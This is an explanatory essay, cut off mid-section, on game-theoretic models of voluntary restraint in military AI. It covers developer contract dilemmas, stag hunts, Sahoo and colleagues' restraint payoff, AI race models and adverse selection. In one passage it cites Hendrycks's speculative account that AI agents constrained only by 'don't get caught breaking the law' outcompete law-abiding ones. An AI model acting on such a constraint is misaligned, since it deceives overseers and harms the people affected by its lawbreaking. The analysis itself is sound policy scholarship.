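# Voluntary Restraint in Military AI Under Competition: Game-Theoretic Models, Adverse Selection and Binding Vetoes

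## Why limiting military AI is hard when rivals compete

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in recruiting, logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence work and target selection. The United States military relies on a small number of technology firms, as Toh and Mullins write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). Some of those firms, and some governments, would like to limit what military AI does or how fast it advances. They hesitate because whoever accepts a limit takes on its disadvantages, while a rival without the limit may benefit. Restraint here means forgoing a military use, a sale or a speed of development that an actor could pursue. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine when restraint can last.

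### Two developers and one contract

Suppose a defence ministry offers the same contract to two AI developers. To win it, a developer must remove its limits on how its models are used, such as bans on mass surveillance of citizens and on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Both developers would prefer that both keep their limits, but each knows that if it alone keeps them, the other will win the contract.

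Two real companies came close to this position in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for those two purposes. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive then told staff he would set the same limits, while OpenAI was negotiating a deal that could result in it replacing Anthropic.

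In an illustrative example, with numbers that come from no published model, the contract is worth 6. If both developers offer the same terms, they split it and get 3 each. If only one drops its limits, it gets all 6. Each developer also counts it as a loss of 2 if the military ends up with an unrestricted model, whichever company supplied it. Assume for now that the ministry has no other supplier, so if both developers keep their limits, it buys on their terms.

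| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limits** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| **A drops its limits** | A: 4, B: −2 | A: 1, B: 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives an actor the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B keeps its limits, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If B drops its limits, A gets −2 by keeping its own and 1 by dropping them. Dropping is A's best response in both cases, and B's too, because the table is symmetric.

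An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing its choice alone. In this game's only equilibrium, both developers drop their limits and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept them. Neither can reach that outcome by itself, because a developer that restores its limits alone falls from 1 to −2.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. T (the temptation) is the payoff from dropping restraint alone, R (the reward) from mutual restraint, P (the punishment) from both dropping it, and S (the sucker's payoff) from keeping it alone. A game between two identical players is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and here 4 > 3 > 1 > −2. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) extends this to any number of actors, with computer-checked proofs. If each actor gets a higher payoff from dropping restraint whatever the others do, but all prefer universal restraint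 to everyone dropping it, then everyone dropping it is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for all of them. When the actors are identical, this outcome arises only under those two conditions.

Nothing in this argument requires greed or bad faith. Both developers in the table sincerely dislike unrestricted use, and both end up supplying it.

### Changing one payoff

Now suppose that either developer would lose staff and customers who had believed in its limits if it alone dropped them. This loss lowers the payoff from dropping limits alone from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

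If B keeps its limits, A now gets 3 by keeping its own and only 2 by dropping them, so keeping them is A's best response. If B drops its limits, A still does better by dropping its own (1 against −2). There are two equilibria, one in which both keep their limits and one in which both drop them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. They sometimes also call it an assurance game, because each player lacks assurance about what the other will do.

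A does better by keeping its limits only if it thinks the probability p that B will keep its own is above 3/4. Keeping them earns A an average of 3p − 2(1 − p), and dropping them earns 2p + (1 − p). So even a developer with no temptation to cheat a restrained rival will drop its limits if it thinks the rival has a 70% chance of keeping its own. In the original table, no value of p is high enough to make keeping them the better choice.

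This makes information about the rival valuable in a stag hunt but nearly worthless in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. During the 2026 dispute, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which HCAMag covered in *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. A public show of solidarity like this can lead players in a stag hunt to cooperate, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making defection more embarrassing.

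Stronger convictions would solve only half the problem. If each developer's loss from unrestricted use rises from 2 to anything above 3, the original table becomes a stag hunt, in which a developer does better to keep its limits if its rival does too, because winning the whole contract no longer makes up for the harm. But once the rival has dropped its limits, a developer gains nothing by holding out, however strong its convictions. The military already has an unrestricted model, so the developer that holds out suffers the harm and loses the contract as well.

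Assuming that rivals have symmetric payoffs is also convenient but risky, because one player who gains by departing is enough to end mutual restraint. In Dasdan's example, both players get 3 from mutual restraint, but the first gets 2 from departing alone and the second gets 4. The second player departs whatever the first does. The first would have stayed restrained if the second had, but now gets 0 from restraint and 1 from departing, so it departs too.

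Researchers disagree about which game describes military AI, and there is probably no single answer. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma between two rival states. The defence minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the other side honours a limit, and the worst is to honour the limit while the other side accelerates. The paper treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But when Cobben, Huang and colleagues had an AI model sort a large catalogue of AI risks into six standard games, the 604 entries that involved strategic interaction fitted an average of three games each. Scholars of arms races also disagree. By Dasdan's account, the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed how states arm themselves as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, while Katzke and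 Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan finds the prisoner's dilemma plausible for frontier AI development but does not claim to have established it.

The case for an agreement between A and B depends on the assumption that the ministry has no other supplier. Suppose a third developer, C, will drop its limits whatever A and B do. If A and B both hold out, C takes the contract, the military gets its unrestricted model, and A and B get −2 each. If both give in, the three share the contract and each gets 2 − 2 = 0. A and B would now rather give in together than hold out together, so an agreement between the two of them to hold out is no longer worth making. An agreement would be worthwhile only if C could join it, because each developer would get 2 if all three held out.

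Such substitutes exist. According to Toh and Mullins, Palantir took over Google's contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, after Google withdrew in 2018. But substitutes can be imperfect. For example, Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the quarrel with Anthropic came to a head, but Axios noted that xAI's model Grok was not a full replacement for Claude. The worse the available substitute, the more closely the situation resembles the two-player table.

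### Three kinds of restraint

A developer sells its model to the armed forces under a contract that forbids certain uses. This restriction costs the developer revenue, and the buyer learns of it at once because it is written in the contract.

*Slowing development* is a different kind of restraint, in which a company or state makes its AI more capable at a slower pace, usually so that safety work can keep up. Whoever slows down loses ground to every rival, and outsiders have trouble checking whether anyone has really done so. The US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, rejected this kind of restraint in its AI strategy of January 2026. It told its leaders to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite behave as its makers intended.

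A country can also develop powerful AI as fast as it likes but *promise not to exploit its lead* against others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country could make such a promise credible, for example by writing principles of sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. The paper acknowledges that current training methods sometimes fail to make models behave as intended, so the written principles might not hold under pressure. The promise is also easy to make while nobody has a lead, and the temptation to break it begins only once a country has one.

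An actor can practise one kind of restraint without the others. Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, although Claude was the first model used in the military's most sensitive work. A state could ban autonomous weapons while spending without limit on faster development. When a company or government announces "restraint", the kind matters because a rival's best response may depend on it. A rival could take the surveillance contracts that a competitor refuses, or pull ahead of one that slows its development.

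### Who the actors are

Developers and armed forces are the obvious parties. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, add universities, research funders and defence firms, because much military AI depends on ordinary institutional decisions, such as whether to accept a military grant, how to license research or whether to sign a partnership. They call restraint in these decisions "socially preferable but individually costly" and describe the result as adverse selection, a term with a narrower meaning in economics. Dasdan also includes states and open-source communities, but warns that listing so many actors together does not show that one set of payoffs fits them all. For example, a university that turns down a grant faces different stakes from a state that turns down a weapon.

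States are the hardest to place because a state can be customer, regulator and competitor at once. As a customer, the Department of War ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. As a regulator, the US government went much further than taking its business elsewhere. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from any dealings with the company, even those unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that courts have since ruled one designation unlawful and upheld another. As a competitor, the US government is racing other states. It may also compete with its own suppliers, because the White House's *National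 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products are unsuitable.

A state that is both customer and regulator can change the payoffs of the companies it bargains with. In the stag hunt above, suppose the state penalizes any developer that keeps its limits. A penalty just over 1 destroys the equilibrium in which both keep their limits, because 3 minus the penalty is then less than the 2 a developer gets from dropping its limits alone. If the penalty is over 2, the developers would rather both drop their limits than both keep them, so they no longer share an interest in restraint.

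### Commitment, enforcement and veto

A *voluntary commitment*, such as Altman's memo to staff, is a promise of restraint that no outside party can enforce. In the original table, such a promise changes nothing because dropping restraint still has a higher payoff than keeping it. In the stag hunt, it may help if the rival believes it.

An *enforced agreement* penalizes a party for breaking its promise or makes breaking it impossible. The enforcer could be a court, a treaty body or the parties themselves. OpenAI's ideas for its Pentagon deal, as a source described them to Axios, included keeping its models in the cloud and having researchers with security clearances track their use. In the original table, a fine of more than 1 on any developer that drops its limits makes keeping them the best response to a rival that keeps them, which produces a stag hunt. Only a fine of more than 3 makes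 keeping them the best response whatever the rival does. With a smaller fine, each developer's best choice still depends on what it expects the other to do.

A *binding veto* is the power to block a transfer, sale or deployment in a way that the actor concerned cannot override. Unlike a fine, which only makes an option more expensive, a veto removes it. Sahoo and colleagues want universities and other research institutions to have this power so they can halt the use or distribution of research when a credible risk of weaponisation appears. The White House has moved in the opposite direction, instructing agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

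The effect of a veto depends on whom it covers. If someone can block both developers from selling without limits, the only possible outcome is that both keep their limits and get 3 each. If the veto covers only A, B's best response in the prisoner's dilemma is to drop its limits and take the contract, which leaves A with −2. In the stag hunt, a veto over A alone is enough for both to keep their limits, because B sees that A cannot drop its limits and does better by keeping its own.

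Much therefore depends on which game the actors are in and who can change it. This raises the questions of whether restraint lasts without enforcement, what a binding veto changes and for whom, and how far anyone can trust models like these as a guide to real arms races when modelers choose the payoffs and seldom measure them.

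## A simple model of restraint without enforcement

The two developers in the contract example could only keep their limits or drop them, but real restraint usually comes in degrees. A university might accept military money for logistics research but refuse it for targeting. In an appendix, Sahoo and colleagues treat restraint as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (full). They define a payoff that determines how much restraint an actor will choose without enforcement.

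### The payoff and the equilibrium

Call the actor's own restraint r and the average restraint of its rivals R. (In the prisoner's dilemma, R stood for the reward from mutual restraint.) The actor's payoff is

U = b(1 − r)R + gr − kr²

The term b(1 − r)R is the military or funding advantage a less restrained actor gains by taking grants and contracts that restrained rivals turn down. It is zero if the actor is fully restrained (r = 1), since it then takes none of them, or if the rivals have no restraint (R = 0), since they then turn none down.

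The term gr is the reputational reward, which Sahoo and colleagues call "ethical signaling". Each unit of restraint adds the same amount to this reward, whatever rivals do.

The term kr² is the cost of restraint. Because r is squared, each equal step towards full restraint adds more to the cost than the one before. Going from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01k, while going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19k. For example, a university may find it easy to give up weapons research but very hard to refuse every grant from a defence ministry.

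To find the best response, consider a very small increase in restraint. Per unit, it earns g in reputation, gives up bR in advantage and costs 2kr. The actor should add restraint until the gain equals the two losses, g = bR + 2kr, which gives

r = (g − bR)/(2k)

or zero if that number is negative. In a symmetric equilibrium every actor plays this best response and all of them choose the same level, so r = R. Solving for r gives g/(2k + b).

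Sahoo and colleagues set b at 0.8, g at 0.3 and k at 0.6. They list these values under the heading "magic numbers" and do not derive them from data. The values give an equilibrium of 0.3/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.15, so each actor settles at 15% of full restraint. Two actors who start elsewhere also reach this level if they keep adjusting to each other. The best response to an unrestrained rival is 0.25, the best response to 0.25 is 0.083, and the best response to 0.083 is 0.194, each closer to 0.15 than the last.

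Competition lowers equilibrium restraint only from 0.25 to 0.15. If b were zero, so that nobody could profit from a rival's restraint, each actor would choose 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. Restraint would still be far from full because it lowers an actor's own payoff and reputation offsets little of that loss. Doubling g to 0.6 would raise the equilibrium to 0.30, a larger increase than removing the competitive advantage would produce. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the low equilibrium to adverse selection, although the payoff involves no private information. In the model, the binding veto they propose fixes restraint at whatever level it enforces.

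### What the actors lose by choosing separately

The paper stops at the equilibrium, but its payoff function can also be used to find the best shared level of restraint. If all actors hold the same restraint r, each gets (b + g)r − (b + k)r². This is highest at r = (b + g)/(2(b + k)), which is 1.1/2.8, or 0.393, more than double the equilibrium level. Each actor then gets 0.216, compared with 0.134 in equilibrium.

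They cannot hold that level without enforcement. An actor whose rival is at 0.393 does best with no restraint, which raises its payoff from 0.216 to 0.314 and leaves the rival with 0.025. Zero restraint is the best response whenever the rival's restraint exceeds g/b = 0.375.

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that an actor facing an unrestrained rival does better by restraining itself. Suppose that each of two actors can choose only 0.393 or 0. If both choose 0, both get nothing, but an actor that holds 0.393 alone keeps 0.025. Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers heading at each other who each want the other to swerve. Each actor in the model wants restraint to exist but wants someone else to supply it, which is free riding.

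The figure of 0.393 is the common level of restraint at which the rivals themselves do best. It does not measure the right amount for society, because Sahoo and colleagues calculate harm to communities in a separate equation and leave it out of U. For the rivals, full restraint by everyone (−0.3 each) is worse than no restraint by anyone (0 each).

The two actors could do better together if their levels could differ. Their combined payoff is 0.432 when both hold 0.393, but 0.504 when one holds 0.917 and the other holds nothing. The actor holding nothing then gets −0.229, so it would agree only if the other compensated it. This result is odd for a model of military restraint, and it comes from the advantage term. One actor's restraint helps the other only by leaving it business, so the combined payoff is highest when one actor gives up its business and the other takes it.

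### Does a rival's restraint invite more or less of mine?

An actor's best response, (g − bR)/(2k), falls as its rivals' restraint rises. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. With two actors and the paper's numbers, B removes 0.067 of restraint for each 0.1 that A adds. The share of added restraint that rivals cancel in this way is called leakage, and here it is two thirds.

The same formula implies that an actor chooses its highest level of restraint, 0.25, when its rivals have none. At R = 0 the payoff is gr − kr², exactly what the actor would get if it had no rivals. This is the opposite of the usual account of arms races, in which a state arms because its rival is arming and would relax if the rival did. Sahoo and colleagues give a version of that account in their main text, where restrained institutions "pay real costs while less restrained competitors gain advantage",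 but in their payoff function an unrestrained competitor takes nothing from a restrained actor.

To see how much depends on this, replace the advantage term with a penalty for being restrained when rivals are not. This variant comes from none of the published papers:

U = gr − kr² − br(1 − R)

Now b measures the business that a restrained actor loses to unrestrained rivals. The penalty is zero if the rivals are fully restrained and largest if they have no restraint. The actor's best response is (g − b(1 − R))/(2k), held between 0 and 1. It rises with the rivals' restraint, R, so restraint levels are now strategic complements.

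The table gives an actor's best response to different levels of rival restraint. In equilibrium the two are equal.

| Rivals' restraint | Original payoff (b 0.8, g 0.3, k 0.6) | Variant, same numbers | Variant with g 0.65, k 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

With the paper's own numbers, changing one term lowers restraint from 0.15 to zero, which is the variant's only equilibrium. Even if every rival started at full restraint, an actor would choose only 0.25, and the best reply to 0.25 is zero.

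With a larger reputational reward (0.65) and a lower cost of restraint (0.3), the variant has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone is fully restrained and gets 0.35 and one in which nobody is restrained and everyone gets 0. The tipping point between them is a restraint level of 0.75. If rivals are at 0.8, the best response is 0.817, the best response to that is 0.839, and restraint rises to 1. If they are at 0.7, the best response is 0.683 and restraint falls to 0. The variant has the same structure as the stag hunt, except that players choose a degree of restraint instead of all or nothing.

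Both outcomes exist only when g lies between 2k and b, here between 0.6 and 0.8. Below 0.6, an actor will not adopt full restraint even when everyone else has. Above 0.8, reputation alone outweighs the lost business and restraint starts on its own. Within the range, a small increase in g from 0.65 to 0.7 lowers the tipping point from 0.75 to 0.5. A campaign that slightly increased the public credit for restraint could therefore change the outcome completely if actors were near the tipping point, but would have no visible effect if they were far below it.

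With these more favourable numbers in the original payoff, the stable outcome for two actors is that one chooses full restraint and the other free-rides by choosing none. Restraint spreads in the other version of the model, even though it gives reputation, cost and competitive advantage the same weights.

### Where the difference comes from

When business moves from a restrained actor to an unrestrained one, the second gains what the first loses. The original payoff includes only the gain, and the variant only the loss. If both are included with equal weight, the two terms add up to b(R − r), because the parts containing rR cancel. The best response is then (g − b)/(2k), which does not depend on the rival's choice. With the paper's numbers, the best response is zero, although both actors would do better at 0.25 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

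The contract example has the same structure, since a developer that dropped its limits gained 3 in contract value whatever its rival did. The rival's choice affected the net gain only because the first developer to drop its limits caused the harm from unrestricted use, and the other suffered that harm whether or not it did the same.

So whether restraint spreads also depends on something other than lost business that changes with the rival's behaviour. A company may look worse for dropping its limits when every competitor still has them, which favours complements. But being the only supplier with limits may attract staff and customers who care about them, an advantage that shrinks once everyone has limits, which favours substitutes. Neither payoff function includes these effects, because g is the same whatever the rivals do.

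*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found in an exploratory analysis that an opponent's behaviour influenced unsafe play. The obvious candidate for a theoretical explanation is shared danger, which most models of AI races start from but Sahoo and colleagues leave out of the actors' payoffs.

### Racing when the winner may cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of restraint without enforcement. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Restraint in this model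 means putting effort into precautions at the expense of speed, which is different from turning down a military contract.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the laggard gets 0.2s. To overtake, the laggard must reduce its own safety to just under s − 0.2, and it then gets about s − 0.2. The laggard does better by overtaking when s − 0.2 is more than 0.2s, or when s is above 0.25. To stay ahead, the leader therefore sets its safety at 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by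 the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In this model, restraint levels are complements. If the laggard were bound to a safety level of 0.5, the leader could raise its own to just under 0.7 and still win. Armstrong and colleagues describe the reverse, a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until nobody gains by cutting further.

They compare three assumptions about information. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everyone's. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

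| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, because then no team can tell whether cutting corners will change the result. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When teams know each other's capabilities as well, a disaster is likely whenever the top two are close in capability.

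More teams make the race more dangerous in most cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a larger field then makes a weak winner less likely. Lower enmity always helps. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply this to a pledge by firms to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half and firms regard the donation as only 40% as bad as a disaster, the pledge lowers an enmity of 0.8 to 0.5 under their formula, and the leader in the example above can raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.4. The pledge helps because it leaves less to compete for, but it works only if the winner keeps it.

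### Adding luck to the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states developing a dangerous military technology. Better performance raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and they call the strength of this link decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more than performance and cutting corners helps little, so both states choose high safety. As decisiveness rises, the race usually becomes more dangerous.

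This changes what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. Two states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. The older model's warning about openness therefore depends on its assumption that luck plays no part.

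They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a weapon ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and the United States pressed ahead at great expense. The example fits, though the spread of the war alone would also have increased secrecy and spending.

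In the basic version of the 2023 paper's model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state's precautions protect both. The states can then free ride, and each becomes more willing to sacrifice its own precautions for a better chance of winning. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, the formula gives a safety level 45% lower than in the basic version, unless safety there was already at its maximum. This matters for military AI because a state can cause an accident with a system that is behind its rival's.

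### Does slowing down alone make rivals slow down?

More recent models treat safety as a use of scarce resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe increases. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe.

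Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the danger depends on the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources can improve safety because firms can then invest in safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the university where two of the three economists work. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

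Their most hopeful finding for voluntary restraint is that if one firm can convince the others that it is committed to moving more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the payoff function of Sahoo and colleagues, by contrast, rivals take advantage of a restrained actor by becoming less restrained themselves.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that even within one model, rivals may either slow down or speed up when a lab slows. In the model, AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. They share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first. If one lab slows slightly, each rival's chance of the prize improves. Each rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But when there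 are three or more labs, extra speed also adds more to a rival's chance of winning than it did before, which is a reason to speed up.

If the labs start out equal, the reason to slow down prevails when the prize is large enough relative to what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With N labs, the prize must be worth more than N(N − 2) times that amount. Any prize is therefore enough with two labs, but it must be worth more than three times that amount with three labs and more than eight times with four. The same small act of restraint could slow a race between two labs but speed up a race among four.

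In Gan's illustrative scenario with three labs, a large cut in research by one lab leads the other two to make smaller cuts. One lab reduces its research from 50% of its computing power to almost nothing, and its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three adopted the restrained lab's level, the risk would fall to 6%.

States may also be too unequal for one to follow the other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or pause. Each pauses whatever the other does if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the game can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause,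 and to race otherwise. But when one state is well ahead, the leader may pause because it is confident of winning and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up.

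## Adverse selection and what it explains

Sahoo and colleagues blame adverse selection for the low restraint in their model. Adverse selection occurs when outsiders cannot tell good actors or goods from bad ones, and the bad ones crowd out the good. Many military contracts are secret, so outsiders often cannot tell how restrained an AI developer is. But restraint can also fail when no information is hidden, and the remedies are then different.

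### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to explain adverse selection. The owner of a used car has learned whether it is good or a "lemon" (a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

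In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, for which buyers will pay only 0.75. At any price, the average quality on offer is at most half the price, so buyers will pay at most three quarters of the price and no cars are sold.

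The market fails because sellers know more than buyers about each car, all sellers get a price based on average quality, and the owners of the best cars are free to keep them. If buyers and sellers were equally unsure, they would still trade.

In health insurance, customers know more than the insurer about their own health. If an insurer raises premiums to cover older people's treatment, the healthiest customers drop out and the average remaining customer costs more to insure. Akerlof cites a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. The figures fit his argument, though people losing their employer's group policy at retirement would also have lowered coverage among those over 65.

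### Four problems that look alike

Adverse selection is easy to confuse with three other problems that also reduce restraint. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Problem | How it works | Example from military AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Adverse selection** | Hidden differences between actors cause the less desirable ones to join, stay or be chosen. | Developers can sign a public pledge against autonomous targeting. Those with the loosest contracts are the keenest to sign, because outsiders cannot read the contracts. |
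| **Moral hazard** | An actor behaves worse after an agreement because nobody can observe its behaviour. | A developer signs the pledge sincerely, then stops checking how a classified customer uses its model. |
| **Free riding** | An actor benefits from the restraint of others while practising less of it. | A developer refuses to sign, but enjoys the lighter regulation that the signatories' conduct has won for the whole industry. |
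| **Competitive displacement** | Restrained actors lose business, funding or position to unrestrained ones, whether or not anything is hidden. | A developer openly refuses surveillance work, and a rival openly takes the contract. |

One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every contract and every use of every model became public. Developers with loose contracts could no longer pass as restrained, and the developer that stopped checking would be caught. The free rider and the rival that took the surveillance contract would carry on as before.

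Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives an openly speculative account of competitive displacement. In it, companies and countries that resist handing decisions to AI lose out to those that do not. AI agents with loose constraints, such as "don't get caught breaking the law", generally outperform agents that must never break it, because they have more options. Rivals then copy whatever works. This process involves selection, since the agents differ and some spread at the expense of others, but it does not depend on anyone being misled about how the agents differ.

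The model Sahoo and colleagues present as adverse selection has neither hidden information nor selection. The actors are identical, each responds to its rivals' average restraint as if it could observe that average, and none of them joins, leaves or is chosen. Restraint stays low only because of its cost and free riding.

The paper also defines an "AdverseSelectionScore", which is 100 times the gap between full restraint and the equilibrium level. The score is 85 with the default values, but because it measures missing restraint whatever the cause, it would still be 75 without any competitive advantage.

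The paper's main text describes competitive displacement rather than adverse selection. Its discussion of "ethics laundering" comes closer to hidden information. There, outsiders judge an institution by how thoroughly it documents its ethics reviews, whether or not the reviews stop anything. If an institution documents everything and the other values stay at their defaults, the formulas give it a perceived responsibility of 100 out of 100 while it prevents about 2% of the harm. An outsider who saw only the paperwork could not tell it from an institution that blocked dangerous projects. If institutions also differed in how much they blocked, outsiders' inability to tell them apart could lead to adverse selection.

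### A list that unravels

This example, which is not from a published paper, applies Akerlof's numbers to developers that differ in restraint. A campaign group publishes a list of responsible AI developers, all of which have promised to limit military uses of their models. The developers' actual restraint, t, is spread evenly from 0 (no limits in practice) to 1 (full restraint). A developer that keeps restraint of t loses t in military contracts.

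Recruits, civilian customers and regulators reward developers they believe are restrained. They cannot tell the developers on the list apart, so each member gets the same reward, 1.5 times the list's average restraint. A developer that leaves the list drops its limits and regains its contracts, but loses the reward. The example excludes moral hazard by assuming that members never secretly relax their limits.

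When every developer is on the list, average restraint is 0.5 and each developer gets a reward of 0.75. Those with restraint above 0.75 give up more than they receive, so they leave. Their departure lowers the average and reduces the reward to 0.5625, so those with restraint above 0.5625 leave next.

| Round | Most restrained member | Average restraint | Reward to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
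| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.281 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.211 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.056 |

The list keeps shrinking towards the developers that had no limits to begin with. If outsiders could see each developer's restraint and reward it accordingly, a developer would receive 1.5t for restraint that cost it t, and all of them would keep their limits. The lost contracts are the same in both cases, so hidden information alone explains the collapse.

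The multiplier of 1.5 is the value outsiders place on restraint they believe in, divided by the value of the military business the developer gives up. For every $100 million in contracts it turned down, a fully trusted developer would gain $150 million from easier hiring, loyal customers and friendlier regulators. The multiplier would be higher if recruits and customers cared more about military uses, or if the military paid less for unrestricted models.

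With a multiplier of 2, the reward when everyone is on the list is 1, which just offsets what the most restrained developer gives up, so the list holds. But the list is fragile, because if the most restrained members left for some reason, the reward would fall just enough that they would not return. With a multiplier above 2, they would return.

The threshold is 2 because the most restrained developer has twice the average restraint. An entry standard would lower the threshold. If the campaign group could identify and exclude every developer with restraint below one third, the average would rise to two thirds, and a multiplier of 1.5 would be enough to keep all the rest. Outsiders still couldn't tell the members apart, but they would know that the least restrained developers had been excluded.

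A benefit that every member receives regardless of the list's average, such as legal advice, also helps. If it is worth 0.1, the unravelling stops once the most restrained remaining member is at 0.4, and if it is worth 0.25, nobody leaves.

The example assumes that developers give up their limits when keeping them is no longer profitable. A developer that keeps its limits out of conviction loses the contracts whether or not it is on the list, so it has no financial reason to leave the list. It might still leave if being listed beside laxer companies embarrassed it.

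### What happened in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry, offers a real test. The industry's trade association launched it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Members had to adopt codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, and each firm assessed its own progress. During the programme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

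King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied which firms joined and whether members improved. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that facilities had to file with the US government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

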